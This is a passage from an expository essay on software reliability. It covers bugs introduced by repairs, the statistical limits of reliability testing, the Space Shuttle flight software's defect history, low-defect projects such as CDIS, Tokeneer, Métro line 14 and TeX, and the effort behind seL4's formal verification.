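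Repairs are also new code, and some of them are faulty. If one repair in ten introduces another defect, clearing 1,000 defects will take about 1,111 repairs, only 11% more, since the first 1,000 repairs create 100 new defects, repairing those creates 10 more, and so on. The more serious danger is that a repair replaces an obvious defect with one that is harder to find.

Qu describes a Linux bug that lasted nineteen years. In August 2006, a developer fixed a deadlock, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever, in the code that lists network connections. The kernel counts the users of each connection record and frees the record's memory when the count reaches zero. After the fix, the code could count the same user twice but subtract it only once, so the count never reached zero and the memory was never freed. Triggering the bug took about 20 minutes of running a particular test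 repeatedly. Nobody fixed it until August 2025.

Repairs can also be incomplete. In January 2024 another Linux developer noticed that some networking code did not check whether certain lengths added up correctly. He could not make it crash, but he added a check anyway. A year later a security researcher found a way around the check. Stenberg reports that AI tools also sometimes suggest fixes that are incomplete or "downright buggy".

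Fixing and checking now limit the pace of bug removal more than they used to. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and others triaged the reports, tested the fixes and managed the releases. According to Jacobs, executives at some large technology companies told Holley that they expected to reassign thousands of engineers for months to do the same for their own products. Stenberg points out that fixing problems may take longer than finding them, and that users then have to wait for a release and install it.

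AI could also increase the number of defects. Holley warns in a footnote that AI-written code may become too complex for people to understand, and that the complexity of bugs could then grow at least as fast as the ability to find them. His argument that future vulnerabilities won't be stranger than current ones depends on people still being able to understand Firefox's code.

Developers can sometimes make a whole class of defects harmless without finding each one. Security researchers had repeatedly broken out of Firefox's sandbox, the barrier that separates websites from the rest of the computer, by altering shared template objects in the browser's privileged code. Mozilla stopped fixing these routes individually and made the templates unchangeable by default. Its engineers later read the logs of the AI search and saw that the models had tried this attack many times and that the change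 had blocked it.

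## How much testing would show that a program is nearly free of defects?

When a team can't find any more defects, it can still run the program and wait for failures. If the program runs for a long time without failing, that is good evidence that it fails rarely, but much weaker evidence that it has few defects, because some defects cause a failure only once in thousands of years.

### Running without failures

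A program can have a failure rate even though it does not wear out and always does the same thing given the same state and input. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the randomness comes from the program's surroundings, which supply unpredictable inputs. If each input has the same small probability p of causing a failure, and K inputs arrive every hour, the chance of running for T hours without a failure is (1 − p)^(KT). This is very close to e^(−rT), where r = Kp is the failure rate per hour.

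An engineer who wants to show that r is below some limit r0 can choose T so that a program exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of surviving the test. That requires e^(−r0T) = 0.05, so T = ln(20)/r0, or about 3/r0. If the program then runs for T hours without failing, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below r0. The time this takes depends on the limit:

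| Limit on the failure rate | One machine | 10,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 4 months | 18 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 34 years | 30 hours |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 3,400 years | 4 months |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 340,000 years | 34 years |

The last row comes from civil aviation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours, though the rule formally excluded software faults. The requirement is less extreme than it looks, because a system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

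Butler and Finelli considered a test that runs until failures occur. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or one failure in about 10 billion hours. A single failure would take 1.14 million years on average to occur, and one failure is too few to distinguish this system from one ten times worse. Testers would have to wait for three failures to limit the risk of rejecting the good system to 5% and the risk of accepting the worse one to 1%. With 10,000 copies running at once, that would take 342 years.

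Littlewood and Strigini asked how long a program that has run for T hours without failing is likely to keep running without failure. Suppose an observer initially treats every failure rate r as equally likely. After the test, the observer's probability density for r is Te^(−rT). Averaging the survival chance e^(−rt) over that density gives T/(T + t) as the chance of surviving a further t hours. This is one half when t = T, so a program that has run for a year without failing has only an even chance of surviving another year, and a 1 in 11 chance of surviving ten more.

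This agrees with the 95% rule, since the same density puts 95% of the probability on rates below 3/T. But a program with a rate just under 3/T has only about a 5% chance of running another T hours without failing, so the 95% is less reassuring than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini admit that their starting assumption is rather unrealistic, but argue that representing ignorance differently would not close the gap of several orders of magnitude between what testers can observe and what safety requires.

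### Common defects and rare ones

A program's failure rate is roughly the sum of the rates at which each of its defects causes failures, and those rates vary widely. The best-known evidence is Adams's 1984 study of IBM products. Mills, Dyer and Linger (1987), in *Cleanroom Software Engineering*, report that in stable released products, the time between failures from a single defect ranged from 18 months to more than 5,000 years. More than half of the defects each caused a failure less than once in 1,500 years. Littlewood and Strigini, citing the same study, report that about a third of the defects each caused roughly one failure every 5,000 years of execution.

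If 5,000 customers run a program continuously, a defect that causes a failure on average once in 5,000 years of use will cause about one failure a year among them. Its failure rate can therefore be estimated without watching one computer for 5,000 years.

At the extremes of this range, one common defect causes as many failures as 3,300 rare ones. According to Mills and colleagues, a team could remove more than 60% of the defects yet lower the failure rate by less than 3%. Littlewood and Strigini also cite evidence from Adams that the reliability of some large systems eventually levels off, because a further repair is as likely to make the program worse as better.

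Suppose a program has 100 defects, each of which causes a failure once in 5,000 years. The program fails about once in 50 years. Thirty machine-years without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than once a decade. Testers would need about 38,000 machine-years to have a 95% chance of seeing all 100 defects cause a failure. Showing that a program rarely fails can therefore take about a thousandth of the testing needed to find all its defects.

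Common defects tend to show up first, so testing becomes less productive as it goes on. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with a command and control system. After 40 failures, testers had run it for 6,380 units of time, and its estimated mean time to failure was 289 units. After 130 failures, the total running time had grown almost twelvefold, to 74,364 units, but the estimated mean time to failure had risen less than fourfold, to 1,054.

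### Reliability growth models

Testers normally repair the defects they find, so the failure rate changes during the test. Reliability growth models use the times between past failures to estimate the current rate and forecast later rates.

Jelinski and Moranda published one of the earliest software reliability models in 1972. It assumes that a program starts with N defects, that each causes failures at the same rate φ, and that each is repaired perfectly as soon as it causes a failure. Just before the i-th failure, N − i + 1 defects remain, so the failure rate is φ(N − i + 1) (Spreij, 1985, *Parameter Estimation for a Specific Software Reliability Model*). Engineers estimate N and φ from the observed times between failures. With 100 defects that each cause a failure once in 1,000 hours, the first failure should come after about 10 hours, and the first 50 within about 690. Finding the last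 defect alone should take 1,000 hours. Removing all 100 would take about 5,200 hours, or seven months of continuous testing.

Goel and Okumoto's 1979 model treats the initial number of defects as random. The expected number of failures by time t is a(1 − e^(−bt)), where a is the expected number of defects and b is the rate at which each one causes a failure. Differentiating gives the failure rate, abe^(−bt). With a = 100 and b = 0.001 per hour, testers should find about 63 defects in the first 1,000 hours, and about 0.7 should remain on average after 5,000 hours. This model also assumes that repairs are perfect and that every defect has the same rate b.

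Adams's data contradict the assumption of equal rates. If 50 of the 100 defects each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years, failures would almost stop once the other 50 were repaired. An engineer fitting either model would conclude that the program had started with about 50 defects and that testing had removed nearly all of them.

Later models allow unequal rates, and some predict well over short periods. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, accept that growth models can predict reliability accurately, given enough failure data from representative use. Littlewood and Strigini found no model that engineers could trust in all cases, and no way to pick the best one in advance. They recommend running several models on a program's own data to learn which has been predicting well, but only for modest reliability targets.

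Butler and Finelli extrapolated to estimate how long it would take to reach a much higher target. They took six programs from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan and assumed that each repair cut the failure rate by a constant factor, which fitted the data. For one program, the fitted line reached the flight-control target after 23 repairs, and the 23rd defect alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs, the last defect that had to be repaired to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear, even if the trend continued perfectly.

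Aviation certifiers reached a similar conclusion. The guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote sets no numerical limit on software errors, because the available methods did not give results anyone could trust enough. By contrast, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating systems at its most demanding safety level, while recognising that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

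### A limit that needs only the number of defects

Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, showed how to forecast a program's long-term reliability without extrapolating from past failures. If a defect causes failures at rate λ, and the team repairs it as soon as it causes one, it survives t hours of testing with probability e^(−λt). A surviving defect adds λ to the program's failure rate, so the defect's expected contribution after the test is λe^(−λt).

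This is small for a common defect, because testers have almost certainly removed it, and small for a very rare one, because it hardly ever causes a failure. It is largest when λ = 1/t, where the derivative with respect to λ, (1 − λt)e^(−λt), is zero. The maximum is 1/(et), where e is about 2.718, so N defects together leave an expected failure rate of at most N/(et), whatever their individual rates.

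If a program starts with 100 defects and goes through 10,000 hours (nearly fourteen months) of testing and repair, its failure rate is at most 100/(2.718 × 10,000), or about 0.0037 failures per hour. The mean time to failure is therefore at least about 272 hours, or eleven days. If the program had started with 1,000 defects, the guaranteed minimum would be 27 hours.

Fenton and Neil's warning against converting defect densities into failure rates applies less here, because the calculation gives only an upper limit on the failure rate and allows for any mixture of common and rare defects. The limit is usually too high, since it would be exact only if every defect had the rate 1/t. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the defects' rates were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over five orders of magnitude, the true failure rate would be about 4.2 times lower than the limit. The mean time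 to failure in the 100-defect example would then be about 1,150 hours.

By this calculation, a program with one defect of unknown rate would need 42,000 years of testing to guarantee the aviation target of less than one failure in a billion hours.

The derivation assumes that the pattern of inputs stays the same and that every repair works. Bishop and Bloomfield argue that breaking these assumptions often matters little in the long run. For instance, if a repair introduces a defect, almost the same limit applies to that defect once the program has run for much longer than it had at the time of the repair. Slow diagnosis matters more. If the program has to fail five times before engineers can locate each defect, the limit is five times higher.

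Bishop and Bloomfield compared the limit with several sets of failure data. In an experiment with three versions of a program containing 31 distinct defects, most of the times between failures were longer than the limit implied, and the only point far below it came from a faulty repair. In data from a telephone switch, the mean time to failure was sometimes more than ten times the guaranteed minimum. In two older data sets, it sometimes fell below the minimum, possibly because the pattern of use kept changing. These results are encouraging, but Bishop and Bloomfield based N on the defects eventually found. A forecast has to estimate N at release, and known defect densities vary too much to make that estimate reliable.

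### More machines and more versions

The 340,000 years in the table are machine-years, so a million copies running in parallel would need four months. Butler and Finelli thought that cost would rarely allow more than ten copies, because they had expensive fault-tolerant computers in mind. For software that runs on ordinary rented machines, testing a million copies would be expensive but no longer absurd.

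Some failures appear only after a program has run for a long time, and running more copies doesn't make them appear sooner. A 32-bit counter that advances a hundred times a second wraps to zero after 497 days. If that causes a failure, a million copies that start from zero and run for four months won't reveal it. Each output must also be checked for correctness, which can take longer than producing it.

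Failures during the test cause a further delay. Littlewood and Wright say in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* that people commonly demand the removal of every known fault from safety-critical software. But a repair produces a slightly different program, and Littlewood and Strigini say that the only way to be confident that the repair did no harm seems to be another long run without failures.

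Testers can sometimes run a program faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system receiving one input a day, with each test taking a tenth of a second, could be shown to meet their flight target after 1.3 years of testing. Flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it this way would save no time. The method suits an emergency shutdown system better, since it acts only when something else goes wrong. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines in which the assumed failure rate for such software is never lower than one in 10,000 demands. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, or three weeks at one simulated demand a minute.

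Another proposal is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version failed on one input in a million and the failures were independent, two or more would fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Testers could measure the first rate and calculate the second. But Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are harder to handle, so different programmers tend to get the same ones wrong.

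This dependence is also easy to miss in a test. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failures, and testers who concluded that the versions fail independently would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

### Evidence from before the test

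Before testing, engineers usually know who wrote the program, how carefully they worked, and how earlier products turned out. This evidence can justify more confidence than the test alone, but only if it is strong.

Littlewood and Strigini worked out what an observer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a program had an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. In one example, the observer had to start by giving it a 46% chance, so the test raised the figure by only four percentage points.

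A company's record might supply the initial confidence. If its last n products all met the target, and the observer began with no opinion about its methods, the chance that the next product will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that chance is about 92%, which leaves an 8% chance of missing a target meant to make disasters extremely rare. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this optimistic, because the next product may differ from earlier ones in important ways. It is also hard to know whether the earlier products met the target without observing them for the same impossibly long periods.

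Evidence that a program has no defects at all would be more useful. If there is a 99% chance that it has none, there is at least a 99% chance that it will never have a software failure. Bishop and Bloomfield examine this case in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*. Testing can't provide much of this confidence, because a program with one defect that very rarely causes a failure would almost certainly pass too. The confidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as a very simple design or a proof. It would also depend partly on expert judgement, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues expect to remain part of such claims because people can rarely be certain that a safety claim is true (*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, 2011).

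### Test inputs, real use and attack

All of these calculations assume that test inputs resemble those the program will receive in use. Mills and colleagues made this a requirement of Cleanroom, IBM's method of developing software. A Cleanroom specification includes a probability distribution of expected use, and testers run the program on cases that represent that use. Littlewood and Strigini report that this kind of testing has worked under realistic industrial conditions, and that later use confirmed the predictions.

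Testing predicts reliability less well when the software's use changes. The same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a measurement from one environment to another. In Bishop and Bloomfield's telephone data, the mean time to failure sometimes dropped after years of accumulated use, apparently when new switches went into service with different configurations or patterns of calls. A part of the program that nobody has used before has effectively had no testing time.

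Attackers break the assumption because they choose their inputs. Suppose a program fails on only one of the 2^64 possible values of a 64-bit number. If the values arrive at random, ten a second, the failure will occur about once in 58 billion years, and no feasible amount of random testing is likely to reveal it. But someone who reads the code may notice the special value and send it the same day. A defect that causes a failure once in 5,000 years of ordinary use is hardly worth repairing for ordinary users, but an attacker may be able to exploit it.

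## How close have the most careful teams come?

Testing alone can't show that a large program is nearly free of defects, so the records of the most careful projects matter. The fullest are those for the flight software of NASA's Space Shuttle, which flew from 1981 to 2011. The software was never free of defects, though none ever killed anyone. Its developers kept good enough records that one can estimate how long the last defects would have taken to appear.

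### The Space Shuttle's flight software

The Primary Avionics Software System controlled the Shuttle's engines, steering jets and landing. It had about 420,000 lines of code, according to the National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996). Another 1.4 million lines on the ground built, tested and simulated it, and about 275 people supported the work.

Four on-board computers ran identical copies of the software and checked every few milliseconds that they agreed. This protected the crew against a broken computer but not against a software defect, which all four copies would share. A fifth computer therefore ran a backup program written by a different contractor. By 1996 no crew had needed the backup in flight, but it did stop the first launch. *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (Garman, 1981) recounts that about 20 minutes before the scheduled liftoff, technicians found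 that a small defect prevented the backup from starting properly alongside the primary software.

NASA's history *Computers in Spaceflight* reports that the software cost about $200 million, against an estimate of $20 million, and that its requirements changed more than 2,000 times before the first flight. In 1993 a National Research Council committee put the cost of developing and checking the software at about $100 million a year.

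Most of that money went into changing a program that already worked. Zelkowitz and Rus (2004) describe the routine in *Defect evolution in a product line environment*. A new release came out about once a year and could take up to 28 months to build, so several were in progress at once. The average release changed or added about 45,000 lines. About 26,000 of those were in the core that all missions shared, or about 6% of the core. The developers spent around eight months on the first version of a release and then tested it, while a separate contractor examined the tests. NASA then ran the software on flight hardware, and crews trained with it in simulators, for up to another year before it flew.

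Dividing the $100 million by the 45,000 lines that changed gives about $2,200 a line. This overstates the price of writing a line, since the total also covers all the checking, but the checking is what made the project unusual.

When somebody found a defect, the team repaired it, worked out what had caused it, changed whatever part of their process had let it through, and searched the rest of the program for similar defects. Ordinary teams often stop after the repair.

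The team also left some known defects alone. Any change might introduce a new mistake, so they often postponed repairing a harmless defect until they had a better reason to alter the same module. Zelkowitz and Rus found proposed changes that had waited more than nine years. In a 1982 mishap, a programmer turned a fixed limit of 0.05 g on the Shuttle's acceleration into a value NASA could set for each mission. Somebody supplied 1.61, the same limit in feet per second squared, and nobody converted it. The change looked so simple that the team released it after inspection, without testing it. A crew in a simulator discovered the mistake about a month before it would have flown.

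The 1993 committee admired much of this but found gaps. Inspectors mostly compared one description of the software with a more detailed one, and paid little attention to what would happen if a crew member made a mistake or a piece of hardware failed. An earlier study for NASA had identified rare conditions as the leading cause of problems found late in testing, and had found that handling them better could have avoided over half of all failures in its sample. NASA's Shuttle office wanted to save $3.2 million a year by dropping the separate contractor, but the committee objected and NASA kept the contractor.

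### Defects that could have killed a crew

The Shuttle team graded defects from severity 1 to severity 5. A severity 1 defect could cause the loss of the vehicle or of control over it, however unlikely the circumstances. A severity 2 defect could prevent the crew from completing the mission, and a severity 3 defect was one that users would notice but could work around. Severities 4 and 5 covered trivial departures from the requirements, paperwork errors, and breaches of programming standards.

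The team exempted some defects from severity 1, the top grade. If established procedures ruled out the dangerous situation, or if it required more hardware failures than the design had to tolerate, the team classed the defect as "1N" and counted it with severity 3 in its quality statistics. The severity 1 counts therefore leave out defects that would be dangerous only if crews didn't follow procedures.

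The National Research Council's 1993 report counted 16 severity 1 defects in released versions of the space shuttle's flight software since 1981. Eight were in code that flew, and no crew encountered any of them in flight. Orr, who had worked on checking the software, gives a total of 17 in his 2015 slides, *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*. Seven of the 17 never flew, and another was present only for a launch attempt that ended on the pad. Three flew in code that was not in use. Crews were exposed to the remaining six.

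The crew of the second shuttle flight found the first of the six errors in a simulator in September 1981. A fuel spill had delayed their launch, so they went back to practise an emergency landing in Spain with all three main engines out. All four primary computers froze. The fault was in a routine that rearranged the supply of propellant to the steering jets, working through numbered cases over several passes. If the third engine failed between 0.91 and 1.42 seconds after the second, the program restarted the routine before its setup was complete, with a case number that did not exist. The computers then jumped into unrelated code and got stuck recording the same arithmetic overflow every 345 microseconds. The crew switched to the backup, which worked.

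The team then audited all the code that needed several passes to finish a job. The audit should have caught a second defect in the handling of the same propellant supply, but missed it. Orr's slides suggest that somebody had looked at the right variable and explained it away because the requirements for two kinds of abort were confusing. If an engine failed during the first 1.5 seconds of one operation, the steering jets could fire with no propellant, and switching to the backup would not have helped. The software flew with this defect on at least 24 missions before somebody found it in March 1986.

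Another of the six errors mattered only if an engine failed within 40 milliseconds of liftoff. The program kept a record of how many engines had been working a moment earlier, and a programmer had set its starting value to 0 instead of 3. This error also dated from before the first flight, and somebody found it in 1988 by reading the code.

Five of the six were found during the 32 months without flights after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Software had not caused that accident, but people rechecked the program for anything else that might kill a crew. After flights resumed, nobody ever found another severity 1 defect that had flown.

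NASA's risk analysts estimated that the chance of a software error destroying the Shuttle during ascent was 1 in 600 on the first flight and 1 in 4,400 on one of the last. Their estimate of the total risk fell from 1 in 12 to 1 in 90, so software accounted for about 2% of the risk both times. The Shuttle flew 135 times, which is far too few flights to confirm a risk of 1 in 4,400.

### How long the old defects lasted

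Most defects would never have hurt anyone, and the team removed those much more slowly. Before the first flight, it had already logged 2,764 errors in versions released for testing and training. If the program was then about its later size, that is 6.6 errors per thousand lines of code, close to what the telephone engineers studied by Fenton and Ohlsson found before release, so the programmers started out making mistakes at a fairly ordinary rate.

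*The Legacy of Space Shuttle Flight Software*, a 2011 NASA paper by Orr, Hickey, Klausman and Loveall, reports that at the time of the Challenger accident the program still contained more than 300 defects that people would find over the next 25 years. That is about 0.7 per thousand lines of code. Gerard Holzmann, a computer scientist, cites an industry rule of thumb that roughly one defect per thousand lines remains after all reviews, which would give 420 for a program of this size. By that standard the Shuttle's software in 1986 was only a little better than usual, although few ordinary programs have been examined so closely for 25 years.

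A description of the project on AgileConnection, a website for software developers, reports a much lower figure of fewer than 0.1 defects per thousand *modified* lines over five years. Both figures can be right, because the team had become very good at writing new code while mistakes from the 1970s remained in the old code. Orr (2010), in *Space Shuttle Program Primary Avionics Software System (PASS) Success Legacy*, says that one of the project's aims was to remove every defect that an earlier, flawed process had left behind.

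Orr and Peltier (2010), in a companion presentation with the same title, compared the Shuttle software's reliability with predictions. According to data attributed to Orr, the software had 290 latent defects in 1988, based on a later count. Sixteen of them, or about 6%, caused failures that year, presumably mostly in tests and simulators, since the Shuttle flew only twice. Defects from before 1981 were still being found in 2009.

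Suppose that 6% of the remaining defects surface each year and nobody adds any. After n years, 290 × 0.94^n remain. This number halves every 11 years and falls below one after about 92 years, in 2080. There would still be a fair chance that one defect was left. It would take about 140 years for the expected number to fall to 0.05, at which point the program would probably be clean.

The actual decline was faster, because people also found defects by reading the code. The count of 290 includes only defects found by about 2011. At 6% a year, failures alone would have exposed about 220 of them by then, leaving about 70 for inspections and audits to find.

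The estimate of 92 years may also be too short. The count leaves out defects that nobody had found by 2011, so the true number in 1988 was probably higher than 290 and the true rate lower than 6%. The rate would also probably fall over time, since common defects surface first.

NASA also kept changing the program. At 0.1 defects per thousand lines, changing 45,000 lines a year would add four or five defects. If failures led the team to fix 6% of the remaining defects each year, the number would level off at about 75 (4.5 ÷ 0.06). On these assumptions, even a team this careful would never have reached zero by waiting for failures to reveal defects.

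The team also sometimes lacked the computer time to search harder for bugs. Orr recalls a test of the navigation equipment's calibration that took 18 hours to run on a flight computer in the laboratory. He had three hours of computer time each weekend, so a single run took six or seven weeks. The shortage lasted until NASA moved the fleet to faster computers in 1991.

### Five smaller projects

A program with a tenth as many lines as the Shuttle software should be easier to finish, and several teams have reported fewer known defects than the Shuttle software had. The figures below come mostly from the developers, who had some interest in the result.

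In IBM's Cleanroom method, whose testing Mills and colleagues described, programmers did not run their own programs. They argued through each piece as a group until everyone agreed that it met its specification, and a separate team then ran it for the first time. IBM used the method on a tool of about 85,000 lines that tidied up programs in the business language COBOL. Testers found about 3.4 defects per KLOC, a modest number for code that nobody had run before, and customers reported seven minor defects in the first three years.

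Praxis, a British firm, wrote CDIS, an information system for air traffic controllers in London, and delivered it in 1992. It had 197,000 lines, and Praxis specified much of it in mathematical notation. People found about 0.75 defects per thousand lines after delivery, or roughly 150 in total. Pfleeger and Hatton later examined the project's records and considered this rate low, but they could not attribute it to the mathematical methods alone, because the parts that Praxis had designed formally were not clearly better than the others. Thorough testing of each component seems to have mattered too.

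About ten years later the US National Security Agency paid Praxis to rebuild part of Tokeneer, which controls entry to a secure room by checking a person's card and fingerprint. The agency wanted to know whether such methods were affordable. Praxis wrote 9,939 lines of code in 260 person-days, which included the time spent on the specification and on machine-checked proofs of some properties. Independent testers found no defects in the delivered program. After the agency published the whole project in 2008, other researchers examined it with new tools and found a handful of defects.

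The driverless trains of Paris Métro line 14, which opened in 1998, depend on software that engineers developed with the B-method. They started with a mathematical statement of what the software must do and refined it in stages until a machine could translate it into ordinary code. At each stage, they proved that the new version agreed with the last. The safety-critical part came to about 86,000 lines and required about 27,800 proofs. Software completed more than nine-tenths of these automatically, and people guided the rest in about seven person-months. Railway engineers said in 2007 that nobody had found a defect in this code since the line opened.

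Donald Knuth wrote the typesetting program TeX essentially alone and without proving it correct. He began in the late 1970s and expected to finish within about a year, but the work took up much of the next decade. He logged every mistake he corrected and every improvement he made, and the log had more than 850 entries when he published it in 1989. He then stopped adding features and offered a reward, eventually $327.68, to the first person to report each remaining error. He now reviews the accumulated reports only once every several years, and in 2021 they still included genuine errors.

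| Project | Lines of code | Effort | Defects found later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle | 420,000 | About 275 people in the 1990s | Over 300 from 1986 to 2011 |
| IBM's COBOL tool (Cleanroom) | 85,000 | About 10 person-years | 7 in three years |
| CDIS | 197,000 | About 70 person-years | About 150 |
| Tokeneer | 9,939 | 260 person-days | A handful |
| Métro line 14 | 86,000 | 7 person-months for guided proofs alone | None known by 2007 |
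| TeX | About 25,000, with commentary | Much of a decade for one person | A few every several years |

The last column shouldn't be read as a ranking, because defects in these programs had very different chances of being found. A great many people have used TeX, in ways Knuth never imagined, and he offered a cash reward for finding errors. Tokeneer was a demonstration that never guarded a real building, so only people who went looking for its defects could find any. The Métro software has run for years, but on one railway where it does much the same thing every day, and its users can't easily notice a defect that doesn't disturb a train.

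### What the careful projects had in common

Most of these programs were small, and the largest one grew slowly. In a 2024 report from the Institute for Security and Technology, Nancy Leveson, who chaired the 1993 committee, says claims that the Shuttle's software was "bug-free" are untrue, but she considers it better than more recent work on similar problems. She credits careful planning, a culture that kept experienced people on the project, and NASA's firm control over its contractors. She also credits the Shuttle's tiny memory, which left no room for features that were merely nice to have. Knuth achieved much the same result with TeX by refusing to add anything to it.

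The developers also had an unusually precise idea of what their programs had to do. A train must not move with its doors open, and Tokeneer's rules for admitting people fit in a short document. Careful programming did not help when the Shuttle's requirements were wrong. In May 1992, the crew of Endeavour was trying to reach a stranded satellite when the routine that calculated the engine firings failed to settle on an answer. It stored the Shuttle's position and velocity at one numerical precision and the limits on the calculation at a lower one. The astronauts nearly had to give up the rescue before people on the ground sent up a value that worked. According to the 1993 committee, the requirements themselves were at fault, and inspectors comparing the code with them would have found no discrepancy.

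Low defect rates may not always require a high cost per line. The Shuttle team's 275 people produced about 45,000 new or changed lines a year, or some 160 each. Praxis wrote about 2,800 lines per person-year on CDIS and 8,400 on Tokeneer, assuming 220 working days a year, and IBM's Cleanroom team wrote nearly 9,000. Those rates would be respectable for ordinary software. Part of the difference is that the Shuttle team also maintained 1.4 million lines of ground software and had to fit each change into an old program without disturbing the rest, while the other teams started from scratch.

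Money alone was not enough. Leveson points to new systems for the FBI, the US tax authority and American air traffic control. Like the Shuttle's software, each had a single government customer and a large budget, but these projects spent enormous sums and produced little.

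## What did it take to prove seL4 and CompCert correct?

Praxis produced machine-checked proofs of some properties of Tokeneer. Two research teams went further and proved the functional correctness of programs about the same size. A group in Sydney did this for seL4, an operating system kernel, and a team at the French institute INRIA did it for CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into processor instructions. The seL4 team spent about 23 person-years designing, writing and verifying its kernel, and CompCert had taken about four person-years by 2011. Other figures exist for both, mostly because people count different things.

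### One system call at three levels of detail

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a defect in it can damage everything else on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, which means its developers moved as much as they could, including nearly all device drivers, into ordinary programs outside the kernel. That left 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code.

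*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) explains how the team proved seL4's C code correct. They described the kernel in the proof assistant Isabelle at three levels of detail. The abstract specification states what the kernel does in response to each request, but not how. The executable specification adds the algorithms and data structures. The developers wrote it as a working prototype in the programming language Haskell, and a tool translated it into Isabelle. The most detailed level is the C code, which the developers wrote by hand to make it fast. They then loaded it into Isabelle with an exact definition of what C programs mean.

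A program requests a service from the kernel by making a system call. seL4 has six, and the simplest is yield, which lets a program give up the processor so that another can run. Suppose four threads (independent strands of running code) share the processor. A has the highest priority but is waiting for a message. B and C have medium priority, D has low priority, and all three are ready to run. B is running and calls yield.

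In the abstract specification, the kernel may switch to any thread that is ready to run, or to an idle thread that does nothing. So B, C, D and the idle thread are correct choices, and A is not.

The executable specification has one queue of threads for each priority. The kernel goes through the queues from the highest priority down, switches to the first ready thread it finds, and runs the idle thread only if no other thread is ready. Threads with the same priority take turns, so C runs next.

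In the C code, the queues become an array of lists whose entries are linked by pointers, which are memory addresses. The code has to follow these pointers to find C's record, and it must never follow an invalid one.

The team's design proof shows that the executable specification does only what the abstract specification allows, and its code proof shows that the C code does only what the executable specification allows. Together, the proofs show that the C code does only what the abstract specification allows. This relationship is called refinement, and the engineers of Paris Métro line 14 relied on the same idea.

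To prove refinement, the team defined a relation R between the states of the detailed system and those of the abstract one. For instance, R requires the two to agree on which threads are ready. The team then showed that if R holds between a detailed state s and an abstract state σ, and the detailed system can move from s to s′, the abstract system can move from σ to some σ′ such that R holds between s′ and σ′. So if the two systems start in related states, they stay related however long they run. The model lets user programs do anything with the memory they can reach, so the result also covers faulty or malicious programs.

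Most of the difficulty comes from proving invariants, which are properties that every kernel operation must preserve. For example, the search for the next thread is safe only if everything in the queues is a real thread. If deleting a thread left its old record in a queue, a later yield might read memory that now holds something else, so the team had to prove that no kernel operation ever causes this. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants. This took 80% of the effort in the design proof, and matching the two specifications step by step took the other 20%.

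The developers also designed the kernel to be easier to prove correct. It runs on one processor and mostly ignores interrupts while running. Most system calls check all their arguments before changing anything, so these calls don't have to undo half-finished operations. The programmers also avoided some features of C, such as "goto" and pointers to local variables.

The finished proof covers about 7,500 lines of C. It assumes that the assembly code, the hardware and the 1,200 lines that start the kernel are correct, and at first it also assumed that the compiler was correct. If these assumptions hold, the kernel can't crash or overflow a buffer, and it returns from every system call. The value of the proof also depends on the specification. In the yield example, a kernel that always chose the idle thread would satisfy that part of the abstract specification but never run a user's program.

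### Twenty, 23 or 25 person-years

Klein and colleagues break the effort down as follows.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing, writing, documenting and testing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Reusable proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Abstract and executable specifications in Isabelle | 0.5 |
| Design proof | 8 |
| Code proof | 3 |
| Total | 22.7 |

The usual figure of 20 person-years is rounded down from 20.5, which excludes the 2.2 for the kernel. With the kernel included, the total is 22.7, or about 23. The figure of 25 comes from earlier accounts by the same group. Klein explains in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* that it includes exploratory work and models that the team later abandoned. He attributes about 12 of the 25 to verifying the kernel itself, close to the 11 for the two proofs in the table.

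Toby (2015), a member of the team, told the seL4 mailing list to treat the 2014 paper as authoritative, but Klein and colleagues call its figures for the original proof rough, conservative estimates. The team did not begin recording each person's effort week by week until later.

The work ran from April 2005 to July 2009 and occupied about five people on average. The verification team built its tools while the kernel team was still designing, and the design proof began before the design was complete. The two teams could not have overlapped this way if the kernel had already been finished.

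Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take 6 person-years, or 8 including work on the kernel itself. Most of the saving comes from reusing the tools. Klein had earlier estimated that the same team would need 8 to 10 person-years for a repeat. People new to Isabelle would presumably need longer.

### Dollars per line

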